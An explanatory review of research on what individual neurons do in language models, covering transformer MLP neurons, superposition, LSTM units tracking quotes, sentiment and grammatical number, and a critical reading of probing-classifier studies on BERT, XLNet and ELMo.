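# The functional roles of individual neurons in transformer language models

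## What a neuron is in a transformer, and what it means to find its role

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns probabilities to the tokens that could fill a gap or come next. To do this, it computes thousands of numbers for every token. A neuron is a fixed place in the network where one of these numbers appears. That number is called the neuron's activation, and it changes from token to token.

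Since the first large transformer language models appeared in 2018, researchers have tried to describe what their individual neurons do. One neuron might take high values on past-tense verbs, and another might raise the probability that the next word is "again". *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) lists practical reasons to want such descriptions, including controlling a model's biases and removing neurons it doesn't need. The literature is harder to read than it should be because researchers use "neuron" for different quantities, and because a claim to have found a neuron's "role" can mean anything from a statistical regularity to a demonstrated cause.

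### The transformer layer

The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The list has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a channel through which all the layers communicate. A layer consists of two blocks, which act in turn:

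x′ = x + Attention(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

The attention block moves information between tokens. At the word "it", for example, attention can fetch information about a noun earlier in the sentence. The MLP block (for multilayer perceptron; many papers say feed-forward block) works on one token's vector at a time, without access to the others. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model turns those scores into probabilities. Both blocks only ever add to the stream, so the way to delete something from it is to add its negative. (The formulas here leave out bias terms and the normalisation step that rescales the vector before each block in modern models.)

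### ELMo, BERT, XLNet and GPT-style models

*Deep contextualized word representations* (2018) introduced ELMo, which is older than the other models and is not a transformer. ELMo uses a recurrent network, which processes a text one word at a time and carries a state forward. It runs over the sentence in both directions, so each word gets a vector that depends on the whole sentence.

BERT, introduced in *BERT* (2018), is a transformer trained to predict randomly masked tokens from the text on both sides.

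XLNet also uses context from both sides, but it predicts words one at a time, in varying orders. Given "the cat sat down", it may predict "cat" from "sat" and "down" in one order, and "down" from "the" alone in another. This is meant to avoid a simplification in BERT, which predicts several masked words as if they were independent of one another.

GPT-style models, including GPT-2, Llama, Gemma, OLMo and Qwen, predict each token from the ones before it.

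### Two quantities with one name

In *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) studied ELMo, BERT and XLNet, and defined a neuron as one dimension of a representation, however complex the operation that produced it. They used the vector that a layer passes on as the representation, so in a transformer each of their neurons is one coordinate of the residual stream, also called a hidden-state neuron. The base version of BERT has 768 of these per layer, and Durrani and colleagues searched all 9,984 across the embedding layer and the 12 layers above it. The survey by Sajjad and colleagues uses the word more broadly, for one dimension of any component's output, including each of the 64 outputs of an attention head.

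Most work since 2021 instead uses "neuron" to mean a value in the middle of an MLP block. The block expands the token's vector, typically to four times its length, applies a nonlinear function to each entry separately, and then compresses the result back to the original length. The MLP neurons are the entries just after the nonlinear function. BERT base has 3,072 of them in each layer and 36,864 in all, none of which are among the 9,984. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) reserves "neuron" for values after such a function and uses "unit" or "dimension" for everything else. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from the company Goodfire, follows the same usage.

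"Neuron 412 of layer 7" refers to different things in a 2020 probing paper and a 2026 paper, even for the same model. The MLP block compresses its output back to 768 coordinates, and researchers have sometimes analysed those as neurons too. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) needed far fewer MLP neurons than MLP output coordinates to account for a model's behaviour.

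### Plain and gated MLP neurons

In the original design an MLP neuron has two vectors of learned weights. The input vector v determines when the neuron activates, and the output vector o determines what it then does to the residual stream. For a token with vector x:

a = φ(v · x)

contribution to the residual stream = a × o

The dot product v · x is large when x points in the same direction as v. The function φ is the nonlinearity, and the simplest choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron's output vector is the same for every text, and only its activation a varies. The block's output is the sum a₁o₁ + a₂o₂ + … over all its neurons, so one neuron's contribution can be isolated exactly.

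A ReLU neuron can add some amount of its output vector or do nothing. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU that dips slightly below zero but never past about −0.17, so its neurons can also subtract a small amount of their output vectors.

It does change for most recent models. Llama, OLMo, Mistral and Qwen use a gated design called SwiGLU, in which each neuron has two input vectors, a gate vector g and an up vector u:

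gate = g · x and up = u · x

a = SiLU(gate) × up, where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The contribution is still a × o. (SiLU also goes by the name Swish, and some papers write "in" where others write "up". Gemma models use GELU in place of SiLU and are otherwise the same.)

Suppose that for some token the gate is 2 and up is −1.5. SiLU(2) is about 1.76, and multiplying it by −1.5 gives an activation of about −2.64. The neuron therefore subtracts about 2.64 times its output vector from the residual stream. If that vector points towards "again", the model becomes less likely to produce "again". If the gate is −3 instead and up is still −1.5, SiLU(−3) is about −0.14 and the activation is about +0.21, so the neuron adds about 0.21 times the same vector.

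| Gate | Up | SiLU(gate) | Activation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.76 | 2.64 | adds the output vector strongly |
| 2 | −1.5 | 1.76 | −2.64 | subtracts it strongly |
| −3 | −1.5 | −0.14 | 0.21 | adds it weakly |
| −3 | 1.5 | −0.14 | −0.21 | subtracts it weakly |

The effects in the lower half are weak because SiLU never falls below about −0.28. But in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) found that for some neurons these effects are more than noise, so SiLU can't be treated as a slightly rounded ReLU. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026), the paper on their browsing tool, returns to one of these neurons, in the final layer of OLMo-7B. Its output vector lies close to the direction for "again". Over a sample of about 20 million tokens, the gate was positive and up negative 67.7% of the time, so the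 neuron mostly suppressed "again". Both were negative only 17.34% of the time, and the strongest of those cases came where "again" was the right next word or a plausible one, such as after "once". The strongest positive activations overall came with both inputs positive and showed no visible pattern, so someone who looked only at those would have missed what the neuron does for "again".

A neuron pole is one sign, positive or negative, of a neuron's activation. Researchers often treat the two poles separately because they have opposite effects and can occur in unrelated texts. Both poles can matter. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Tigges and colleagues found that neurons exert most of their influence above the 97th percentile of their activations and below the 3rd. A pole is still a fairly coarse unit. For example, the positive pole of the "again" neuron combines the case where both inputs are positive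 with the case where both are negative.

### Why the coordinates of an MLP are special

The same point has different coordinates on different axes, and the axes a network uses may not have any particular meaning. In a purely linear network they have none. If a network computes W₂W₁x, we can rotate the middle layer by any rotation matrix O and have the next layer undo the rotation. The result is W₂O⁻¹OW₁x, which is the same function. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) concludes that a single neuron in such a network could represent anything without any change in the output.

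A nonlinear function that acts on each entry separately removes this freedom. ReLU turns two neurons' values of (1, −1) into (1, 0). If one first rotates the axes by 45 degrees, the same point has the coordinates (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1), so the result depends on the axes. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) say that such a layer has a privileged basis, meaning that something in the architecture sets its coordinate directions apart and encourages meaningful properties to line up with them. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) offers a way to check trained networks for this alignment, and its experiments support the link between the choice of function and the directions around which activations cluster. Even so, many MLP neurons do not line up with anything recognisable.

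Every block reads from the residual stream and writes to it through a linear map, so one could rotate the whole stream, rotate every matrix that touches it to match, and get the same model. The architecture therefore does not encourage features to align with individual dimensions of the stream, and a hidden-state neuron is by design an arbitrary axis.

In trained models, however, a few residual-stream coordinates take values up to 20 times larger than any other, which should not happen if the axes were arbitrary. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters, where a typical layer had 20 to 60 such outlier coordinates out of 1,280. They ruled out the normalisation step and rounding errors. They also trained models with random rotations between the stream and the layers. These models performed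 as well as the original and had no outliers in the stream, so transformers evidently don't need the outliers. The remaining candidate was Adam, the usual training algorithm, which scales its updates separately for each weight and so depends on the axes.

Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, tested the suspicion directly by training GPT-2 models with different optimization algorithms. They measured kurtosis, a statistic that is about 3 for a bell curve and rises with extreme values. Kurtosis was 140 with Adam and about 3 with plain stochastic gradient descent. A smaller experiment with 12 million parameters, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, provides similar evidence.

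This does little to support treating hidden-state neurons as natural units. The same outlier coordinates are large on every input, and Kaul and colleagues suspect that they are a meaningless by-product of training. A study can correctly find grammatical information in BERT's hidden-state neurons, but there is less reason to assume that BERT's 768 axes are better places to look for it than another set of 768 axes.

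### Polysemantic neurons, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A polysemantic neuron responds to several apparently unrelated things. One hypothesis to explain this observation, called superposition, is that the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction spread over many neurons. A "feature" here is roughly a property of the input that the network represents, though the term has no agreed definition. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n, which leaves room for many more features than neurons. Because these directions are not exactly perpendicular, the features interfere, and one active feature looks like faint activity in others. The interference is low if most features are absent most of the time.

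Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. If two neurons are the axes of a plane, and two features are perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to those axes, each neuron responds to both features. But there are only as many features as neurons, and a rotation can give each feature its own axis. With three features in the same plane, no rotation can do this, and the features are in superposition.

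A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for finding such directions. It is a second network, which learns to rewrite a model's activations x as a few active features from a large dictionary:

f = ReLU(W₁(x − b) + c)

reconstruction of x = W₂f + b

The list f is usually much longer than x, and training rewards accurate reconstruction while keeping most of f at zero. Each column of W₂ is one feature's direction. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied the method to a one-layer transformer and extracted many interpretable features. Researchers still disagree about whether such features are better units of analysis than neurons.

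### Correlating, carrying information and causing

Calling a neuron a "plural neuron" means, at a minimum, that its activation correlates with plural nouns. To test this, researchers can run the model over a body of text and compare the neuron's activations on plural nouns with its activations on other tokens. A neuron can show this correlation and still be active mostly on other tokens. For example, if 5% of tokens are plural nouns, and the neuron is active on all of them and on a fifth of all other tokens, only about one activation in five falls on a plural noun. Lists of texts that strongly activate a neuron are also correlational evidence, and they show only the top of its activation range.

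A second claim is that the neuron carries usable information about number. The standard test is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property of the text from the model's activations. If the probe succeeds on words it has not seen, the information was available, at least from the combination of neurons the probe could read. Durrani and colleagues assume that if a simple linear model can predict a linguistic property from the representations, the representations implicitly encode it. But the researcher adds the probe, so its success doesn't establish that later parts of the language model use that information. For this reason, Sajjad and colleagues distinguish corpus statistics and probing from methods that bear on the model's own predictions.

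The strongest claim is causal, for example, that the model chooses "are" over "is" partly because of this neuron. Testing it requires an intervention such as ablation, in which the researcher replaces the neuron's activation with zero, an average or a value from another input, and checks whether the choice of verb changes. Attribution methods estimate such effects from gradients, without making each change separately, so their evidence is less direct. A neuron's weights are evidence about mechanism. They show the direction the neuron would add if it were active, but not how often it is active or whether other parts of the model cancel its contribution.

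Researchers often say that a neuron "encodes" a property when they have evidence only that its activation correlates with the property or contains usable information about it. Neither shows whether the neuron affects the model's output. A neuron's activation can perfectly indicate whether a subject is singular or plural and still have no effect on the verb form the model predicts, if later layers get that information from elsewhere. Conversely, a neuron with nearly the same activation on every token gives a probe no information about the text, but setting it to zero can damage predictions everywhere if the rest of the model depends on its constant contribution.

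## Single units in recurrent language and translation models

Before transformers, most language models were recurrent, and researchers had already found units in them with recognisable roles. The usual design was the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which carries two vectors from one character or word to the next, a memory c and an output h. A unit, also called a cell or a neuron, is one coordinate of these vectors. At step t it updates as follows:

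cₜ = f × cₜ₋₁ + i × g

hₜ = o × tanh(cₜ)

The network computes three gates and a candidate value, g, from the current input and the previous outputs. The forget gate f, between 0 and 1, sets how much of its old value the unit keeps. The input gate i sets how much of g it adds, and the output gate o sets how much of the result it passes to the rest of the network. The unit holds its value while f stays near 1 and i stays near 0.

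### Quotes, brackets and line length

Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs to predict the next character of *War and Peace* or of the Linux kernel's source code. They coloured passages by the value of one unit at a time. One unit's value started high on each line and fell with every character until the next line break. Other units switched on inside quotation marks, comments, or the parentheses after an "if", and the value of another rose with the indentation of the code.

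The quote unit kept its state over about 230 characters, although the training procedure passed error signals back over only 100. Karpathy and colleagues suspect that such units develop on shorter passages and then generalise. To hold a value that long, a forget gate must stay very close to 1. If nothing new enters, a gate value of 0.99 leaves only 10% of the stored value after 230 characters, whereas 0.999 leaves 79%. Some forget gates in these networks stayed above 0.9 almost all the time.

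The LSTMs also predicted closing brackets and line breaks much better than a model limited to the previous 20 characters, as one would expect if they used such units. But Karpathy and colleagues didn't switch any of the units off, so their evidence about each one is correlational, and they chose which examples to show. In a 2015 blog post on these experiments, Karpathy estimated that about 5% of units were interpretable, said he found nothing interpretable in a large portion of the rest, and called many of his conclusions "slightly hand-wavy".

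### The sentiment unit

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained an LSTM variant with 4,096 units only to predict the next byte of text in 82 million Amazon product reviews. They then trained a linear classifier on labelled reviews to predict whether each review was positive from the units' values at the end of it. One unit contributed far more than the others. On IMDB film reviews, a threshold on that unit gave 92.30% accuracy, against 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues took this to suggest that one unit's value contains almost all of the model's information about sentiment.

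That doesn't follow, because the other units could hold the same information a second time. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, checked this by retraining the classifier without the sentiment unit. They used IMDB and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of single sentences from film reviews:

| Units available to the classifier | IMDB accuracy | SST accuracy |
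|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 92.28% | 91.76% |
| Sentiment unit only | 91.46% | 88.52% |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.77% | 91.87% |

Removing the unit lowered the score by half a point on IMDB and had no effect on SST. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on SST, each using 100 randomly chosen units, and most of them beat the sentiment unit. It is still remarkable that a single unit does nearly as well as thousands, but the rest of the network also contains plenty of information about sentiment.

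Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit only from the classifier's input and left the language model intact, so their result doesn't show how the unit affects the model's own predictions. Radford and colleagues had tested this by fixing the unit at +1 or −1 at every step while the model generated reviews. With +1 it produced praise ("Best hammock ever!"), and with −1 it produced mostly complaints, with some positive sentences mixed in. They suggest that the mixture may reflect the training data, which has over five times as many five-star as one-star reviews. The experiment is causal evidence that the unit can steer the output, but they published samples without counting how often the sentiment changed. Also, in ordinary text the unit's value moves with the sentiment of the latest sentences instead of staying at an extreme.

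*Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* found that, in later language models, a single direction in activation space mostly captures sentiment. Such a direction can combine many neurons.

### Two units that carry grammatical number

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, started with ablation rather than with a unit that looked interesting. Their LSTM had two layers of 650 units and was trained on Wikipedia. They gave it sentences such as "the boys near the car greet the guy" and counted it correct if it assigned "greet" a higher probability than "greets" after "car". A model that makes the verb agree with the most recent noun fails this test. They then repeated the test 1,300 times, each time with a different unit fixed at zero.

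Only two units, 776 and 988, consistently brought accuracy on the difficult sentences down to around chance:

| Sentence | Intact model | Unit 776 at zero | Unit 988 at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural subject, singular noun in between ("the boys near the car greet") | 92.0% | 48.0% | drop of less than 10 points |
| Singular subject, plural noun in between ("the boy near the cars greets") | 87.2% | drop of less than 10 points | 54.2% |
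| Verb directly after the subject ("the boy greets") | 100% | drop of less than 10 points | drop of less than 10 points |

Lakretz and colleagues also showed how these units work. At a singular subject, unit 988's input gate opens and the unit stores a value. The input gate then mostly closes and the forget gate stays near 1, so "cars" can't overwrite the value stored at "boy". Just before the verb, the output gate opens, and the unit's outgoing weights push singular and plural verb forms in opposite directions. Unit 776 does the same for plural subjects.

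To find what keeps those gates in position until the verb arrives, Lakretz and colleagues trained a regression to predict from the units' activity how deeply nested each word is in the sentence's grammatical structure, then examined the units with the largest weights. One of these, unit 1150, was active from the subject to the verb and dropped sharply afterwards. Its connections to the forget gates of 776 and 988 were exceptionally positive and those to their input gates exceptionally negative, a combination that makes a unit retain its value. These findings come close to a full account of a small mechanism. The evidence is weakest for unit 1150, because they report a significant loss of accuracy from ablating the syntax units as a group, not from ablating 1150 alone.

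Ablating units one at a time also missed some units that can compensate for one another. No single unit mattered for easy sentences, but a classifier could still decode the subject's number from the network without units 776 and 988, at least until the next noun. Lakretz and colleagues traced part of this to ten other units that encode the number of the most recent noun. Zeroing all ten together hurt performance on easy sentences significantly more than zeroing random groups of ten.

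The results also depended on the test sentences. On sentences from an ordinary corpus, zeroing unit 776 lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but zeroing unit 988, the singular unit, had no comparable effect. Testing on that corpus alone would therefore have missed unit 988.

### Ranking units in translation models

To find the number units, Lakretz and colleagues had to decide in advance to look for grammatical number. Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, wanted a method that needs no such decision. They reasoned that if a property matters for translation, separately trained models should each develop a unit for it. They trained 18 LSTM models on United Nations documents, three for each of five target languages and three that only copied English, and scored each unit by its best match in any other model:

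score of unit i in model m = the largest |correlation(i, j)| over all units j in all other models

Bau and colleagues tested the ranking by setting units to zero in the encoder, the half of the model that reads the source sentence. The encoder layer they studied had 500 units. In an English–Spanish model, erasing the top 50 lowered BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with reference translations, by 15 to 20 points. Erasing the bottom 50 lowered it by only 2 or 3. They also tried a method that ranks directions, each a weighted combination of units. Erasing just five directions lowered BLEU by 15 points. So even in these networks, some of the most important information was carried by combinations of units rather than by single units.

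Many of the top units had nothing to do with grammar. For two of them, the word's position in the sentence explained around 90% of the variation in activation. Others responded to parentheses, dates or noun phrases. One unit in an English–Arabic model had positive activations on present-tense verbs and negative activations on past-tense ones, including irregular forms such as "held". Its best matches in the other translation models correlated with it at 0.5 to 0.7 in absolute value, but the best match in models that only copied English reached 0.33. Tense units therefore seem to develop because translation requires them.

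Bau and colleagues then tried to change translations by setting units. For this step they needed labels to find the units that best predicted the tense, number or gender of the translated word. They moved each chosen unit to its average value for the desired property, or beyond it. Changing one unit turned past tense into present in 67% of cases. Changing present to past worked in 49%, and in another 42% the altered word no longer matched any tensed word in the translation. With five units, they changed number in at most 37% of cases and gender in 21%, and adding more units did not help. In some of their published examples they set units to values such as 10 or −50. An LSTM's output h always lies between −1 and 1, so those examples show how the rest of the model reacts to an extreme input more than what the unit does at values it can take.

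In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), from the same research group, also applied the cross-model ranking to an LSTM language model, with a similar result. In translation, erasing the top 50 of about 2,000 units again lowered the BLEU score by 15 to 20 points, while erasing the bottom 50 lowered it by 0.5. They compared this ranking with one from a probe trained on labels such as parts of speech. Erasing the probe's top units hurt translation less than erasing the top units in the cross-model ranking, so the units that best reveal a word's part of speech are not the ones that translation depends on most.

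To estimate how many units share a property, Dalvi and colleagues also counted the units that made up the top 25% of the probe's weight for each label. The count was only a couple for names of months, but several dozen each for nouns, verbs and adjectives. Of the ten words that most activated one month unit, nine were months and the tenth was "presidential". Units outside the count can also carry the information. For English parts of speech in the translation model, a probe retrained on the top 20% of units reached 91.2% accuracy, and one retrained on the bottom 20% still reached 87.2%.

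The difference between top and bottom units was about twice as large in the language model as in the translation model. Dalvi and colleagues speculate that translation models spread information more evenly. They also point out that their translation model read sentences in both directions and their language model in only one, which could explain the difference just as well.

### What striking cases show about the other units

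A single well-tested case proves that training can produce such a unit, which wasn't obvious in advance, but it provides very little evidence about how common such units are. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) warns that explaining a network through one unit assumes that the unit is typical of the others and is responsible for a distinct part of the network's behaviour. The recurrent studies give little support to the first assumption. Karpathy could interpret about one unit in twenty, and Lakretz and colleagues found two long-range number units among 1,300.

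The second assumption needs testing for each unit, because a clear response pattern is a poor guide to importance. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) ablated units in image classifiers and found that those which responded selectively to one class mattered no more than unselective ones, and somewhat less in one set of networks. This result does not hold for every network, since units 776 and 988 show that selective units can be crucial. An ablation that has no effect can also be misleading, because, as *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) notes, other units may be redundant with the ablated one. This happened with the ten short-range number units.

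### From recurrent units to transformer neurons

Researchers applied the main methods for studying neurons in recurrent models to transformers with few changes. They still rank neurons, set them to zero, and fix them at chosen values to see how the output changes. However, a neuron in a transformer can take part in a computation that spans several words in a different way than one in a recurrent model.

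An LSTM unit can hold "plural subject" from "boys" until the verb, because its new value is computed partly from its old one. A transformer computes an MLP neuron's activation at each token without using the neuron's previous value, and earlier words can affect it only through attention. In "the boys near the car greet", an MLP neuron could therefore be active at "boys" and inactive on the next three words. When the model reaches "car" and has to predict the verb, attention can still retrieve the neuron's output from "boys". A researcher who looked for a neuron that stays active from subject to verb might find none, even in a model that handles agreement perfectly. A hidden-state neuron carries a value from layer to layer at the same token, not from word to word.

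Radford and colleagues suggest that the LSTM's gates may make meaningful properties more likely to line up with single units, because the gates act on each coordinate separately. This reason for examining individual coordinates also applies to MLP neurons in transformers, but not to the hidden-state neurons that Durrani and colleagues later ranked with probes in BERT and XLNet.

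## Probing classifiers applied to BERT, XLNet and ELMo

Dalvi and colleagues tried a ranking method on recurrent models in 2018. Durrani and colleagues adapted it to transformers to find out how few hidden-state neurons a probe needs to label words correctly, and which layers those neurons are in. They used the base versions of BERT and XLNet, with 9,984 hidden-state neurons each, ELMo with 3,072, and a transformer version of ELMo with 7,168. None of these are MLP neurons. When a model split a word into several tokens, they used the values at the last token.

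The probes had four tasks:

| Task | What the probe predicts for each word | Number of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | Its grammatical category, such as plural noun or past-tense verb | 44 |
| Semantic tagging | Its kind of meaning, such as person, location or event | 73 |
| Chunking | Whether it begins or continues a phrase, and of which type | 22 |
| CCG supertagging | How it combines with the words around it | 1,272 |

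In CCG (combinatory categorial grammar), "the" in "the city" has the label NP/N, meaning it joins with a noun on its right to form a noun phrase. A verb's label specifies its subject and objects in the same way, so supertagging a sentence is almost equivalent to working out its full grammatical structure.

### From probe weights to a ranking

The probe is a logistic regression. For each label it computes a weighted sum of all the neurons' activations, and it turns these sums into probabilities. Training minimises the following loss over the weights θ:

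L(θ) = −Σᵢ log P(tᵢ | wᵢ) + λ₁ Σ|θ| + λ₂ Σθ²

Here tᵢ is the correct label of word wᵢ, so the first part is small when the probe gives correct labels a high probability. The L1 and L2 penalties discourage large weights. The L1 penalty pushes all weights toward zero equally hard, whatever their size, so weights that contribute little end up at or near zero. The L2 penalty pushes hardest on large weights, which tends to spread weight across neurons with similar activations. If two neurons have identical activations and their weights must add up to 2, the L1 penalty is 2λ₁ however the total is split between them. The L2 penalty is 4λ₂ if one neuron gets all of it, but 2λ₂ if each gets 1.

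With L1 alone, the probe might keep one of the two neurons and drop the other, making distributed information look focused. With L2 alone, almost every neuron would keep some weight, making a neuron specialised for one label harder to spot. Dalvi and colleagues had combined L1 and L2, a method called elastic-net regularisation, because they expected networks to contain both focused neurons and distributed groups.

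To rank the neurons, Durrani and colleagues first sort them by absolute weight, separately for each label. They start the list with the top neurons that together make up a small percentage of each label's total weight. Then they raise the percentage step by step, adding the new neurons each time. A neuron can therefore rank high because of a single label, and a rare label such as "interjection" has as much influence on the list as "noun".

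The ranking depends on λ₁ and λ₂, which Durrani and colleagues chose by trying many pairs and scoring each one:

S(λ₁, λ₂) = 0.5 × (A_top − A_bottom) − 0.5 × (A_unpenalised − A_penalised)

A_top and A_bottom are the probe's accuracies when it keeps only the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked 20% of neurons, with all other inputs set to zero. The last two terms are its accuracies with all neurons, first without the penalties and then with them. A good pair separates high-ranked from low-ranked neurons and reduces overall accuracy only slightly.

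Durrani and colleagues used the same 20% cut to check the finished rankings on test data:

| Neurons kept | BERT, part of speech | XLNet, part of speech | BERT, CCG | XLNet, CCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 96.04% | 96.13% | 92.16% | 92.55% |
| Top 20% | 90.16% | 92.28% | 75.13% | 76.48% |
| Random 20% | 28.45% | 58.17% | 71.11% | 63.71% |
| Bottom 20% | 16.86% | 44.64% | 59.13% | 62.42% |

The ranking looks very effective for parts of speech. For CCG in BERT, however, the top neurons beat random ones by only four points, which Durrani and colleagues attribute to the network spreading complex information redundantly.

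This is weaker evidence than it looks. The search had already selected penalties that make the gap between top and bottom large, so a large gap is partly built in. Also, the probe kept its old weights when it lost 80% of its inputs. A low score for the bottom neurons shows that this probe gave them little weight, which is how they got to the bottom in the first place. It doesn't show that they contain little information. (The zeros also went only into the probe, not into the language model.)

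### Minimal sets of neurons

For their main result, Durrani and colleagues trained a new probe on the top 1% of neurons, then another on the top 2%, and so on, until the accuracy came within 0.5 points of that of a probe trained on all the neurons.

| Task | BERT | XLNet | Transformer ELMo | ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 400 (4%) | 400 (4%) | 430 (6%) | 368 (12%) |
| Semantic tagging | 400 (4%) | 400 (4%) | 716 (10%) | 307 (10%) |
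| Chunking | 1,000 (10%) | 1,000 (10%) | 860 (12%) | 983 (32%) |
| CCG supertagging | 1,500 (15%) | 1,500 (15%) | 2,365 (33%) | 1,014 (33%) |

With 400 neurons, part-of-speech accuracy was 95.86% in BERT and 96.49% in XLNet, slightly higher than XLNet's accuracy with all 9,984 neurons. The percentage of neurons used differs a lot between models, but the number used for parts of speech is nearly the same in a model with 3,072 neurons and one with 9,984.

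These sets are "minimal" only for a given ranking and tolerance. When Durrani and colleagues allowed a loss of about 2 points, 250 neurons were enough for parts of speech in BERT and XLNet. For CCG in BERT, 698 neurons, fewer than half of the reported 1,500, gave 91.73% on the test data. This was 0.43 points below the full probe, which met the stricter tolerance.

Durrani and colleagues conclude that syntax needs more neurons than word-level properties. The number of labels can't fully explain the difference, because chunking has the fewest labels and still needed 1,000 neurons. But part of the difference could come from the probe rather than the language model. The search selected much weaker penalties for CCG than for the two word-level tasks in all four models, and for chunking in BERT and XLNet, and weaker penalties leave weight on more neurons. Penalties can't explain the chunking results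 in the two ELMo models, where they were at least as strong as for the word-level tasks and chunking still needed more neurons.

### Memorisation and selectivity

Many words almost always have the same part of speech, so a probe that could recognise each word and memorise its usual tag would score well even if the model had computed nothing about grammar. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring this with a control task. They give every distinct word a random label, drawn from the same distribution as the real ones, and keep it fixed in all contexts, so that "city" might always count as a past-tense verb. A probe can learn this task only by memorising each word's label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

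On the first layer of ELMo, Hewitt and Liang's linear probe reached 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Its accuracy on real parts of speech was practically the same, but it could have achieved this by memorising. Durrani and colleagues used linear probes for this reason and because their ranking needs one weight for each pair of neuron and label.

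For parts of speech in BERT, their reported accuracies and selectivities imply these control scores:

| Neurons available to the probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 9,984 | 96.04% | 81.59% | 14.45 |
| Top 400 | 95.86% | 64.18% | 31.68 |

Even a linear probe could predict meaningless labels correctly for four out of five words when it was given all the neurons. Cutting the input to 400 neurons lowered accuracy by 0.18 points on the real task and by 17.41 points on this control task.

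The smaller probe memorises less because it has about 17,600 weights instead of 439,000, and random labels take more weights to fit than real tags. Words with the same real tag tend to have similarities in the model's vectors, so a few directions can separate past-tense verbs from everything else. A random label groups unrelated words, so the probe has to pick out each one individually, and with 400 coordinates it has fewer weights to do so.

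Durrani and colleagues also take the higher selectivity as a sign that they selected the right neurons, but it is weak evidence. Hewitt and Liang got a similar effect without selecting any neurons. When they restricted the linear probe's weight matrix to rank 10, which limits the probe to ten directions, control accuracy fell from 71.2% to 64.0% and real accuracy only from 97.2% to 97.0%. Any 400 neurons might raise selectivity in the same way, and Durrani and colleagues don't report selectivity for a random 400.

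Control tasks have critics too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a different probing method, which scored 74.48% on a control task for parts of speech. This made it the least selective method in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, but another experiment in the same paper suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on random labels can only come from the probe. The objection has some force, since the labels depend on the word's identity, which the model's vectors do contain. Selectivity is still used: *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability, presents it as the standard baseline, and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts it by assigning random labels to positions in a chain of reasoning instead of to words.

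### Random neurons do almost as well

Durrani, Dalvi and Sajjad extended the study in *Discovering Salient Neurons in deep NLP models* (2023, first released in 2022), applying the same procedure under the name Linguistic Correlation Analysis. They dropped both ELMo models and added two multilingual models and RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but was trained differently. They also loosened the tolerance from 0.5 points to 1 and reported sets of 5% of neurons for parts of speech and semantic tagging, 10% for chunking and 15% for more complex syntax.

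The most important addition is a comparison that the 2020 paper lacked. They retrained the probe on equally large sets of random neurons and of the lowest-ranked ones:

| Neurons available to the retrained probe | BERT, part of speech (5%) | XLNet, part of speech (5%) | BERT, chunking (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 96.16% | 96.19% | 95.09% |
| Top | 95.92% | 96.49% | 94.99% |
| Random | 94.12% | 95.19% | 92.57% |
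| Bottom | 93.20% | 91.20% | 91.60% |

The bottom 20% of BERT's neurons had scored 16.86% with the old probe weights, but after retraining, the bottom 5% alone scored 93.20%. The top neurons still do better than random ones, with an error rate of about 4% in BERT against 6%. But we learn very little about those particular neurons from the finding that 4% or 5% of neurons "suffice", because almost any other 5% would nearly suffice as well.

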